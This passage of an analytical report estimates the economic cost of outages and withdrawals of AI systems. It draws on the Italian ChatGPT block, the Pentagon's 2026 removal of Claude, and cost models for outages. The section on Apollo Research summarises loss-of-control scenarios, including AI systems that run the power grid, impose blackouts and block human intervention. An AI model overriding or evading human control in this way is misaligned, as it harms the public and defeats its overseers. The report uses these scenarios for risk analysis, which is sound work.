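The two versions probably differ mostly because they use different measures. The draft found a fall by half only in releases, and its broader measures had not changed significantly either, so both versions suggest that total activity did not fall much. The later version also has more than four times as many users, groups them by account age instead of by organisation, and covers a longer period, in which a two-day dip would partly average out.

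Four days may still be too short, since programmers plan, write, test and revise a program over weeks. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, therefore followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. During Italy's ChatGPT block, Italians' productivity, measured by the projects they started, the code they saved and the changes they proposed, fell by 6.4%. They also took up new programming languages 8.4% less. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

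| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first draft | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | two working days before and after, then three more | four working days before and after | eight weeks before, the four-week block, four weeks after |
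| Main result | releases down about 50% for two days | no overall change in output, and about a third fewer issues closed | productivity down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | not grouped the same way | did more without ChatGPT | lost the most output |

The results for less experienced programmers contradict each other. Novices may have worked harder on their own for a few days and then fallen behind, which would fit the shrinking effect that Kreitmeir and Raschky saw. But the two teams also studied different countries and used different measures, so this is a guess.

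Of the three estimates, 6.4% is the most useful for judging a withdrawal because it covers the whole block. It is an average over everyone, including programmers who never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had used it (an invented share), users would have lost about 19% on average. Some Italians also kept using ChatGPT through a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their own estimates as a lower bound, whereas Bonabi and colleagues concluded from their checks that evasion had hardly affected theirs.

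Neither team could use this data to estimate the loss in money. GitHub's public record includes a lot of volunteer work and leaves out the private code that companies pay for. Companies also often forbid VPNs on their computers, so their staff may have lost more than hobbyists did.

### Why the Italian figures are out of date

Italians in 2023 had barely begun to rely on AI, and ChatGPT made many mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. These errors could explain why novices did better without it for a few days. Losing a much more reliable model would presumably be more disruptive.

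Substitutes also remained available, so a programmer who lost ChatGPT lost only one place to ask questions and paste code. The block did not cover GitHub Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology and at the time completed code as a programmer typed. Two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, had launched a few weeks earlier.

By 2026 people had built much more on these systems. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that American military staff wrote software with Anthropic's tool Claude Code and made AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) to search large amounts of data. Removing such a system also removes the work people have put into it, and little such work existed in Italy in April 2023.

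### Four days without language models

A small South Korean study shows in more detail what people do when they lose these tools. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to go four working days in a row without them. They recruited eleven people and excluded one who broke the rules. Six of the other ten were students, and the rest were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a model, and did an interview of about an hour at the end.

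Most of them could still do their work, but more slowly. They often underestimated how long a task would take without help, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. They found ordinary web searches surprisingly laborious. Some accepted lower quality, such as a computer science student who stopped having her English emails to her professor corrected. Others asked colleagues, which they had avoided because people who ask what they could easily look up are called "finger princesses", an insult in Korean slang. Two of them found the human help better.

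One student gave up organising information, and said she would not have taken part in the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, since she had never done one without ChatGPT. Another student put work off until the study was over. The developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug", because he had been copying code back and forth without fully understanding it.

The participants also noticed benefits. They understood their own reasoning better and felt that the results were really theirs. One computer science student decided she did not need to learn to write code without help, because her profession was research. That decision may be sensible for each person, but if many people make it, the fallback of working without AI becomes weaker.

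Oh and colleagues did not measure output or money, and ten volunteers would be too few for a national estimate. In a calculation of losses, postponed work would count as backlog and may cause little loss, abandoned work would count as a loss, and worse emails would not show up in any statistics. Waiting was reasonable because everyone knew that the models would be back in four days, but it would not be reasonable in a permanent withdrawal.

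The payment is weak evidence of how much participants valued language models. Each received 70,000 won, about $48, or $12 for each day without the models. That also paid for the diary and the interview, so they accepted less than $12 a day for giving up the models. People with more to lose would not have volunteered, as the remark about the coding assignment shows. The figure is probably far too low for someone with a deadline.

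### More frequent outages

Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted major disruptions of four AI services using Downdetector, its website where people report problems. It calls a day a major disruption if a service gets more than ten times its median number of daily US reports. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), an article on an engineering society's blog, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

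| Service | Major disruption days, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini (Google) | 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |
| **Total** | **51** |

Claude had a major disruption on 43% of the days in that quarter. The other three services had 12 between them, up from at most 6 a year earlier, so Claude accounts for most of the increase. Part of the increase may be due to user growth. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole period from January 2025 to April 2026, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily at the end, even if it failed no more often. Reports about Claude averaged 2,830 a day in March, three times as many as in February. Ookla attributes Claude's disruptions to rapid growth, which overloads a service as well as adding people who report problems.

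The count also does not distinguish a ten-minute failure from one that lasts all day, and a report to Downdetector can mean anything from a total outage to a missing chat history, so it is better evidence that people notice failures than of how much time they lose. Reports about Microsoft Copilot cluster on weekdays, which suggests that people miss it mainly at work.

Some of these failures began at other companies. On 20 October 2025 the fault at AWS led to more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and nine days later a fault at Microsoft's cloud service Azure led to almost 96,000. Both faults spread to AI services. In November 2025, according to Oh and colleagues, a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT.

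### When rival services fail together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all had problems at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times from the companies' status pages. Anthropic reported errors at 6.23 am Pacific time (9.23 am in New York and 2.23 pm in London), and OpenAI told Wired that its fault began at about 7.43 am. OpenAI reported a repair at 9.15, Anthropic at 9.16 and xAI at 10.05. Each company fixed its problem within about three hours, and all three had problems at the same time for roughly an hour and a half. The OECD's incident record, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, also lists Google's Gemini, but an AI wrote the text and ITPro does not mention Gemini.

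The causes of the Claude, Grok and ChatGPT outages are only partly clear. SpaceX, which owns xAI, said that an outage at its data centre in Memphis had affected Grok, and apologised to the companies that rent computers there. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, so a failure at one site probably took down both Grok and Claude, though SpaceX did not name its customers. OpenAI blamed a "routing error" for ChatGPT's failure. Some users suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude, but a routing error could also have happened independently.

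Simultaneous failures matter because many organisations would use one AI service as the fallback for another. Suppose that two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for less than one hour a year. If one in ten failures hits both, that rises to almost nine hours. In the second case, a company that assumed independence would expect only a tenth of the actual time without either service. It would also have set the share lost in the outage cost formula close to zero for hours in which its staff had no AI at all.

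The danger is greater if the overload theory is correct. OpenAI could easily take on one of Claude's customers, but perhaps not all of them within an hour. Notice would help, because a government that withdrew one AI service over several months would give competing services time to add computers.

After the September failure, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised companies to use several models, keep fallback procedures and plan for AI being unavailable. Using several models would not have been enough that morning if a company had chosen these three. Dai also complained that customers cannot assess their risk when AI companies don't disclose what their services depend on. A buyer would have needed to know about the Memphis data centre to see that Claude and Grok might fail together.

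### What short outages leave out

The studies of the Italian block and the reports on 3 September contain no estimate of the national cost of losing AI. They would also be a poor basis for one, because the Italian studies cover programmers' public work in 2023, Ookla counts complaints, and ITPro reports durations. Dai said that downtime can quickly lead to lost revenue and delayed decisions, but gave no figures.

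A government would not learn much about withdrawal by measuring the losses from the 3 September outage, either. As with cloud failures, most people can wait for the service to return, and hardly anyone hires staff, retrains or buys another system because of an outage that lasts one morning.

A longer outage could cause different kinds of harm from a short one. An office might manage for a week by relying on its experienced employees, then find that they cannot do everything for six months, or that newer employees never learned the work. It might also discover AI in places where nobody had looked for it, such as the software of a supplier's supplier, where a two-hour failure might look like an ordinary delay.

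### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

The American government ordered a much longer removal in 2026. On 27 February President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out what they already had, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a note by the law firm Taft. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company.

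The department relied heavily on Claude. It was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the military was using it in the war with Iran, mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A sudden outage in March would have left analysts on those systems with no other approved model to use.

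The 6 March memo that CBS News obtained gave commanders and contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan to limit the risk. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that officials had to start with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. A lawyer quoted there expected a flurry of exemption requests, partly because contractors might struggle to tell whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

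The deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains how:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| First memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 29 September |

The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Even listing the uses was difficult, because software companies use each other's products and a customer may not know which ones depend on Claude. A survey asking users what losing Claude would cost them would have missed the same hidden uses.

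### What the removal cost

Air Force Times describes some of the costs, but nobody quoted there gave a total. Joe Saunders, who heads a government contractor, spoke of "a substantial cost" and lost productivity, and said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. One official said staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir, which makes the military's targeting and intelligence software Maven, had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the program. Its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but that is the price of the whole service, not the cost of rebuilding.

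A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was simple. Rebuilding the tools around the model, passing security reviews and retraining people would take longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, also worried that users who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different mistakes its successor made. An outage would not reveal this problem with switching, because the same model comes back afterwards.

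Some staff delayed on purpose. Several people expected Anthropic and the government to settle, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly for that reason. The Korean volunteers had put off work in much the same way. People who think a service will return have little reason to build a fallback, so a government that wants a service withdrawn quickly probably has to convince them that the withdrawal is final.

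The removal nevertheless went faster than Saunders had feared. In September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster. Michael had a reason to present the change as a success, but users plausibly lost little once a good replacement was running.

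The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's story, and hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) adds that the BBC's sources had seen Claude in active use the week before. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, unless those users were all in the last tenth. Either way, the withdrawal had taken a little over seven months instead of six.

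The withdrawal was also narrower than the original order. In August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the ban for agencies outside the Pentagon, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Civilian agencies could still buy Claude for $1 a user until the end of October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026).

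The appeals court's majority gave weight to Hegseth's fear that a model with too many safety restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Fear of an outage was therefore part of the case for withdrawing Claude. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Much of that money presumably went to competitors, so it can't be added to the Pentagon's expenses as a loss to the country.

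The Pentagon never had to give up AI, because OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the designation, and Google's and xAI's models were also available. A sudden outage in March would have been much more disruptive than one in September, after the department had put other models in place. Someone estimating the effects in March could have concluded that Claude was almost impossible to remove, although the department needed only about seven months to do so.

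Michael said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, was a mistake, and the department now uses several. This protects it if one supplier fails or has a dispute with the government. It would help less if several models failed at once, as two of the replacements, ChatGPT and Grok, did on the morning of 3 September, although the military versions may run on separate computers.

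## How would one estimate the cost of switching off an AI system?

An estimate has to start by describing the event, because removing Claude from the Pentagon, for example, would have cost a very different amount as a sudden outage than as a phase-out. The analyst then lists the tasks that depend on the AI, finds out what could replace it in each, works out how fast people would adapt, prices the work that doesn't get done, and adds the losses that spread to others. These steps supply the terms of the basic formula in the introduction. No published estimate appears to apply all of them to an AI system, so the evidence on how well each step works comes mostly from power cuts and floods.

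### Describe what stops, for how long and with what notice

The analyst first has to specify whether the shutdown order covers one model, all of one company's models, or every model of a certain kind. If it covers one model, most users can switch to another from the same company, and the main cost is checking that their software still works. If it covers all of the company's models, users can still switch to rival services. If it covers every model of that kind, they have to rely on people and older software.

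An order against one AI company can do more damage than a list of its AI's uses suggests. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in British financial firms, describes a firm that uses one outside model for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and reading new customers' documents. Each of these may not be critical alone, but if they stop together, they all need replacement staff at the same time. An analyst who estimated the cost of each one separately might count the same twenty people as replacements for all of them.

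The length of the outage matters because losses rarely grow in proportion to it. In its survey of Texan electricity customers, Brattle found that the average household would pay about $31 to avoid a day without power and about $44 to avoid three days. Tripling the one-day figure would give about $93, roughly twice the surveyed amount for three days.

The value of notice depends on whether it gives people enough time to do something useful. A warning lowered what households would pay by only $1.65, but they were not told how far ahead it would come. When asked separately, 38% said they would need at least a day's warning to reduce the trouble much, and 20% said no warning would help.

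### List the tasks and check each fallback

Shelby starts from the services that customers rely on and traces every AI component behind them, including those inside products the firm has bought. This is difficult because teams often add AI to their work without recording it. The Air Force's contractors had the same problem with Claude.

The next step is to sort the uses by what would happen without the AI. Shelby calls a use "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if it could go back to a slower method such as manual work, and "irreducible" if it has no workable alternative. A bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model can fall back on the rules if it has maintained them, but the use is irreducible if it has scrapped them.

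Firms may well overstate their fallbacks. Shelby argues that a manual fallback counts only if it has staff, if they can still do the work without the AI, and if they practise often enough. Otherwise the use is irreducible, whatever the firm's records show. An analyst should therefore enter the fallback as a number, ideally the number of tasks that staff completed the last time they worked without the AI. If a firm needs to complete $Q$ tasks a day and its fallback can handle $F_t$ of them on day $t$, the share lost is:

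$$s_t = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{F_t}{Q}\right)$$

Holdover sets $s_t$ to zero at first, and with AI, how long it lasts depends mostly on the task. A monthly report can wait two weeks without harm, but a customer on a chat page will probably leave within minutes.

### Work out how fast people adapt

In this invented example, firms A and B each use AI to handle 10,000 customer enquiries a day, and each unanswered enquiry costs $20. The AI stops permanently and without warning. Firm A has kept enough staff to answer 6,000 enquiries a day, and firm B enough to answer 1,000. Each week, each firm adds enough people to answer another 500 a day.

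| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries unanswered on the first day | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Loss on the first day | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Time until the firm answers everything | 8 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Loss until then | $2.52m | $11.97m |

Firm A leaves 4,000 enquiries a day unanswered in week one, 3,500 in week two, and so on down to 500 in week eight. These daily shortfalls add up to 18,000. Multiplying by seven days and by $20 gives $2.52 million. Firm B's shortfalls add up to 85,500 over its 18 weeks, which gives $11.97 million by the same calculation.

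Firm B loses 2.25 times as much as firm A on the first day and 4.75 times as much by the time both have recovered. A one-day outage would reveal only the 2.25. So would an outage of a week, because neither firm has any new staff until week two. The general formula explains the difference:

$$L = 7p\left(\frac{G^2}{2r} + \frac{G}{2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the cost of an unanswered enquiry, $G$ is the number unanswered on the first day, and $r$ is the number of extra enquiries per day that each week's new staff can handle. The first-day loss is $p$ times $G$. The full loss grows roughly with the square of $G$, because a bigger shortfall costs more each day and takes longer to close.

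A short outage also gives no evidence about $r$. If firm B could add capacity for 1,000 enquiries a week instead of 500, its total loss would fall to $6.3 million, but its first-day loss would still be $180,000. An analyst with only outage data would have to guess $r$, which matters almost as much as the size of the fallback.

In the same example, eight weeks' notice would let firm A hire everyone it needed in advance and lose nothing. Firm B would still be unable to handle 5,000 enquiries a day when the AI stopped, and would lose $3.85 million, about a third of its loss without notice.

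An analyst cannot estimate each firm's loss separately and add up the results. If A and B hire from the same pool of people and each can grow only half as fast, their combined loss rises from $14.5 million to $28.1 million.

Real recoveries are less regular. In the American GPS study, the ports slowly regained half their output while the phone networks got worse every day. New staff need training, so a firm's capacity might hardly grow for a month and then jump. Firms can also become harder to rescue over time without anyone noticing. Shelby warns that a company with a working contact centre behind its AI assistant will be tempted to shrink the centre, which would turn a firm like A into a firm like B.

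### Put a price on the lost work

The $20 in the example corresponds to the value of lost load for electricity. Brattle lists four ways to estimate that value. Researchers can ask customers what they would pay to avoid a power cut, look at what customers spend on generators and batteries, divide economic output by electricity use, or collect data on the costs after a real blackout.

All four methods could work for AI. Researchers could ask firms what a day without AI would cost them, or look at what they already spend on a second AI subscription or reserve staff. They could also divide a firm's output by its AI use, though this carries the same risk as in the introduction's law firm example. The costs of a real failure, such as the overtime that companies paid after 3 September 2026, would be the most reliable evidence, but only for failures that last a few hours.

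Brattle chose a survey, in which it offered households an imaginary backup service for a single power cut at a randomly chosen price. Those who accepted a low price then saw a higher one, and those who refused a high price saw a lower one. Businesses estimated their costs directly, after going through categories such as lost sales and spoiled materials. Only 3.4% of the households and 1.2% of the businesses contacted completed the survey. Brattle reweighted the answers to match the population, which corrects for differences in size or industry but not for any tendency for people with strong feelings about power cuts to answer more often.

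The introduction's warning about prices per unit applies here too. A one-hour power cut costs small businesses $666,907 per megawatt-hour, against $3,964 for households, mainly because small businesses use so little electricity. Many small firms probably use AI similarly, making a few queries a day that the rest of their work depends on, so it would be safer to estimate the cost per firm.

### Apollo Research's estimate of an AI-caused blackout

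Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have already used the value of lost load to price a disaster involving AI. They were studying loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They found 40 scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were specific enough to price.

In one of these, utilities let AI systems manage the electricity grid, and the systems start imposing longer and longer blackouts to balance it. By 2028 some of them block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, and took their price from Brattle's figures for cuts of 8 and 16 hours:

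| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Electricity not delivered | 82 million MWh | 246 million MWh |
| Price per MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Loss | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

They averaged the two to get $2.26 trillion. (They print the low estimate as $0.82 billion, but the average works only if it is trillion.)

The calculation is easy to follow and to correct, but its weakest part is the price. Brattle also asked about cuts of one and three days, and warned planners not to use those values directly for long emergencies, because the kinds of cost change and the wider economy is affected. Stix and colleagues used prices for even shorter cuts to estimate the cost of a three-month emergency.

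The method makes more sense if the shortage comes as repeated short cuts. A 5% shortfall would mean one cut of about eight hours a week for every customer, and a 15% shortfall would mean a 16-hour cut every four or five days. The price for a single cut might be roughly right at first. But after a month, restaurants would presumably have bought generators, factories would have moved their shifts, and firms with little cash might have closed. The calculation leaves out adaptation and bankruptcies.

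The cost depends even more on who loses power. At Brattle's household prices, the same shortage would cost only $0.12 trillion to $0.27 trillion if grid operators could cut off only homes. But Texan grid companies rarely cut off the large industrial customers that draw power directly from the high-voltage network. Excluding those customers raises Brattle's average price for a one-hour cut from $35,685 to $61,394 per megawatt-hour, so ordinary cuts could cost more than Stix and colleagues estimated.

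The range also understates the uncertainty in the price, because the price comes from one survey in one American state and is applied to two continents. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a paper on when power companies should send out repair crews before a storm, varied the value of lost load across its plausible range, and the estimated benefit changed by a factor of ten.

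As a rough check, the United States and the EU together produce about $12 trillion in three months. The $2.26 trillion is almost a fifth of that, lost to an average shortage of a tenth of their electricity. That is possible, because a factory without power for part of a day can lose the whole day's production, but it depends on people not being very good at working around cuts.

The $2.26 trillion is the cost of a misbehaving AI, not what the utilities would lose by removing the AI from the grid. In another scenario from the same study, which is closer to a withdrawal, humanity agrees to shut down AI-run companies that have taken over much of the world's production. Stix and colleagues put the loss at $16.7 trillion, which is 15% of today's world output, because output fell by about that share between 1929 and 1932. They call this extremely conservative, since the scenario describes decades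 of disruption. A bigger problem is that the calculation uses no information about AI, so the result would be the same whether every company had kept its old staff or none had.

### Add the losses of suppliers and customers

When firm B stops answering enquiries, its customers and suppliers lose money too. Economists mostly use two kinds of model to estimate such indirect losses.

An input-output model is built from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. It treats these purchases as fixed recipes, so a bakery that needs 30 cents of flour for a euro of bread will always need 30 cents. If $x$ is the list of what each industry produces, $A$ the table of recipes and $d$ what final customers buy, then:

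$$x = Ax + d, \quad \text{so} \quad x = (I - A)^{-1}d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 when tables are multiplied. The formula counts the flour in the bread, the wheat in the flour, the fuel for the tractor, and so on.

A computable general-equilibrium model describes households and firms that respond to prices. If call-centre services become scarce, their price rises and firms use more email or branch staff. The model solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

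Suppose a bank spends 5% of its costs on call-centre services, and the supply of these services falls by 40%. If the bank must use its inputs in fixed proportions, its output also falls by 40%. If it can substitute other inputs as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, its output falls to $0.6^{0.05}$ of normal, a loss of about 2.5%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for an AI system. Economists disagreed over the same question in 2022 when estimating what Germany would lose without Russian gas.

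Koks, Carrera and colleagues (2016), in *Regional disaster impact analysis*, compared the two approaches on the same simulated floods of the river Po in northern Italy. One of their models keeps recipes fixed. Another also has fixed recipes but lets undamaged firms and regions take over production until they reach full capacity. The third is a general-equilibrium model. The table gives the estimated loss to the whole of Italy from a flood in the Veneto region, if recovery takes a year:

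| Speed of recovery | Fixed recipes | Fixed recipes, others take over | General equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast at first | €598m | €85m | €107m |
| Steady | €967m | €574m | €397m |
| Slow at first | €970m | €597m | €361m |

The model with fixed recipes gives the highest loss every time, up to seven times as much as the lowest. Koks and colleagues expected this, because models with fixed recipes don't let firms adapt and so tend to overstate losses, while general-equilibrium models tend to understate them. Their general-equilibrium model assumes that workers and machines can move freely between industries, which is unrealistic for a town whose factories have flooded.

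The models disagreed mostly about the effect on the rest of the country. In the fast recovery, the model with fixed recipes estimated a total loss of €598 million, only €156 million of it in Veneto. The other models estimated losses there of between €94 million and €130 million. Every other region also lost in the fixed-recipe model, but they gained in the model in which others could take over.

An analyst can use this to choose a model. If a government withdraws one company's AI, competitors can take over, so a model with substitution is more realistic. If it withdraws all AI of a certain kind at once, every region is in the position of Veneto. Fixed recipes would then be a reasonable approximation for the first few weeks but too pessimistic as people adapted. The table also shows that recovery speed can matter as much as the choice of model, since the general-equilibrium loss more than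 triples when recovery starts slowly.

Input-output models can also make losses look too small if analysts treat an outage as a fall in demand instead of supply. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) describes a model that treats the electricity lost in the 2021 Texas blackout and the power cuts after Hurricane Ian as a fall in consumer demand. If an analyst did the same for AI, the model would count the lost orders for data centres and computer chips but leave out the customers whom firm B left waiting.

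To avoid counting the same loss twice, the analyst should count only the value each firm adds. Suppose firm B leaves an enquiry unanswered and loses a $100 order for goods it would have bought from a wholesaler for $60, and the wholesaler would have paid the manufacturer $45. The three lost sales add up to $205, but customers go without only $100 of goods. Subtracting what each firm would have paid its supplier gives losses of $40, $15 and $45, which add up to $100. If the customer orders from a competitor instead, firm B still loses its $40, but the country loses almost nothing.

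Economists disagree about indirect losses even after an outage. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) cites the US Department of Energy's estimate that the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States cost $4 billion to $10 billion. An estimate made in advance for an AI system will be less certain.

### From an outage to a permanent withdrawal

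The methods above can price a withdrawal if the analyst keeps going after the recovery. In the first days, the daily loss is close to that of an outage. It falls while firms rebuild their fallbacks, and then settles at the benefit forgone. If firms finish rebuilding on day $R$, the total loss by a later day $T$ is:

$$W(T) = L_R + b\,(T - R)$$

Here $L_R$ is the loss up to day $R$ and $b$ is the benefit forgone per day. Suppose people cost firms A and B $2 more per enquiry than the AI did. Once people answer all 10,000 daily enquiries, each firm loses $20,000 a day for as long as the AI is gone. The figures below leave out the extra wages during the rebuilding.

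| Time since the withdrawal | Firm A | Firm B | B's loss as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $0.08m | $0.18m | 2.25 |
| Until each has recovered | $2.52m | $11.97m | 4.75 |
| One year | $8.7m | $16.8m | 1.9 |
| Ten years | $74.4m | $82.5m | 1.1 |

How well a firm prepared matters most in the first months and hardly at all over ten years. Firm B loses nine times as much on the first day as it eventually loses each day. The comparable ratio in the British satellite estimates, between outage losses and ordinary benefits, is about 29. Multiplying Firm B's first-day loss by the number of days in ten years would give $657 million, about eight times too much.

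The benefit forgone, $b$, will not stay constant, however. If AI systems abroad keep getting better and cheaper, firms that cannot use them will fall further behind each year. On the other hand, someone may invent a safer substitute. Over a long period, $b$ is the number that matters most, and outages provide no evidence about it.

A decision-maker also has to subtract the harm that the withdrawal prevents. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on regulating AI by its uses, gives a rule for an AI system that has got worse and now fails at a rate $p_1$, when the fallback fails at a lower rate $p_f$ but costs $f$ more per task. If a failure costs 1, withdrawing the AI reduces the total loss only when $f$ is less than $p_1 - p_f$. In the example, if a wrong answer costs $20, the same as no answer, and people cost $2 more per enquiry, withdrawing the AI saves money only if it fails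 more than 10 percentage points more often than people do.

The rule assumes that the fallback can take over every task immediately, which is not true of either firm. It still shows that official statistics will always make withdrawal look like the better choice if regulators collect reports of AI failures but not the cost of doing the work another way. The analyst has to get $f$ separately, from firms that disclose it or by estimating it.

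How much the firm loses also depends on how well the AI was working. Shelby points out that a credit-scoring model can become steadily less accurate while still scoring every application on time. Its owner would then lose less by switching it off than one would estimate from usage figures, and might not realize this.

### The data that an estimate lacks

Nobody could fill in these formulas for a whole country today. The best-documented input is use by task. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in their third survey, published in November 2024, that about three quarters of British financial firms used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. According to Shelby, about a sixth of the uses relied on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. AI companies also know what people ask their models to do, and Anthropic has published breakdowns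 of its users' conversations by type of work. But the survey is two years old, and counts of firms or conversations don't show how many tasks a day would stop or what firms would do instead.

Data on retained staff are much worse, because companies publish how many people they employ but not how many could still do the work without AI. If two firms both report fewer contact-centre staff, the one that moved them to other jobs might be able to bring them back within days, while the one that dismissed them might need months.

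Almost no results of drills without AI seem to be available, partly because the law doesn't require such drills. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reviews existing rules on emergencies and recovery and finds that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans only as one way to make a system robust. British financial firms do have to set a limit on how long each important service can be down and test whether they could stay within it. Some have probably tried working without their AI, but the results would normally go to managers and regulators, not to the public. *The Law of Stop* proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going when AI is interrupted, which would presumably make drills more common. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) also recommends regular "AI-off drills", though mainly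 to preserve workers' skills.

Analysts know much more about what a disruption costs per unit than about how quickly people recover from it, and existing cost models reflect this. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* identifies the origin of each input to its estimates. It takes the cost of a cancelled flight from the accounts of Delta and Southwest, but assumes that an airline can catch up after an outage at 1.4 to 2.5 times its normal capacity.

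A single firm could get the missing numbers cheaply with a drill like the one suggested earlier for ambulance control rooms. Every few months, it could switch off the AI for one team for a day and count how many enquiries the team answers, which would give $F$. It could also record how long new staff take to reach that level, which would give $r$. The firm should announce only some of these days in advance, to show how much notice helps.

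Another option is to skip the total loss and ask only whether a better fallback is worth its price. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, a power company compares the cost of sending crews out before a storm with its own expected loss, so it needs no general value of lost load. In the invented example, firm B would save $9.45 million after a sudden withdrawal if it had firm A's fallback. If there is a 5% chance of such a withdrawal each year, the extra fallback is worth about $470,000 a year. At 50 enquiries per person per day, firm B would need 100 more people, so it could spend about $4,700 a year on each. That would pay for training former staff and calling them in for drills, but it is far too little to keep them employed.

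## At what point does a high cost make withdrawal impractical?

Withdrawal doesn't become impractical at any particular cost, because even an expensive withdrawal is worth it if the AI system would otherwise do more damage than the withdrawal costs. For example, paying $17 million to withdraw a system is worth it if that prevents $50 million of harm, but not if it prevents only $10 million.

### Weighing the cost against the harm

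A withdrawal pays for itself by day $T$ if

$$W(T) < E_{\text{on}}(T) - E_{\text{off}}(T)$$

Here $W(T)$ is the cost of the withdrawal up to that day, as calculated in the previous section. $E_{\text{on}}$ is the expected harm if the system keeps running, and $E_{\text{off}}$ is the expected harm from doing the work another way. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

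In the previous section's example, a year without AI costs firm A $8.7 million and firm B, which has kept fewer staff, $16.8 million. Suppose researchers find a flaw that could make the AI leak customers' records, and a leak would do $500 million of damage. Assume for simplicity that people never leak records. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and if it is 10%, the expected harm is $50 million.

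| Result after one year | Firm A, at once | Firm B, at once | Firm B, after eight weeks' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of withdrawal | $8.7m | $16.8m | $8.6m |
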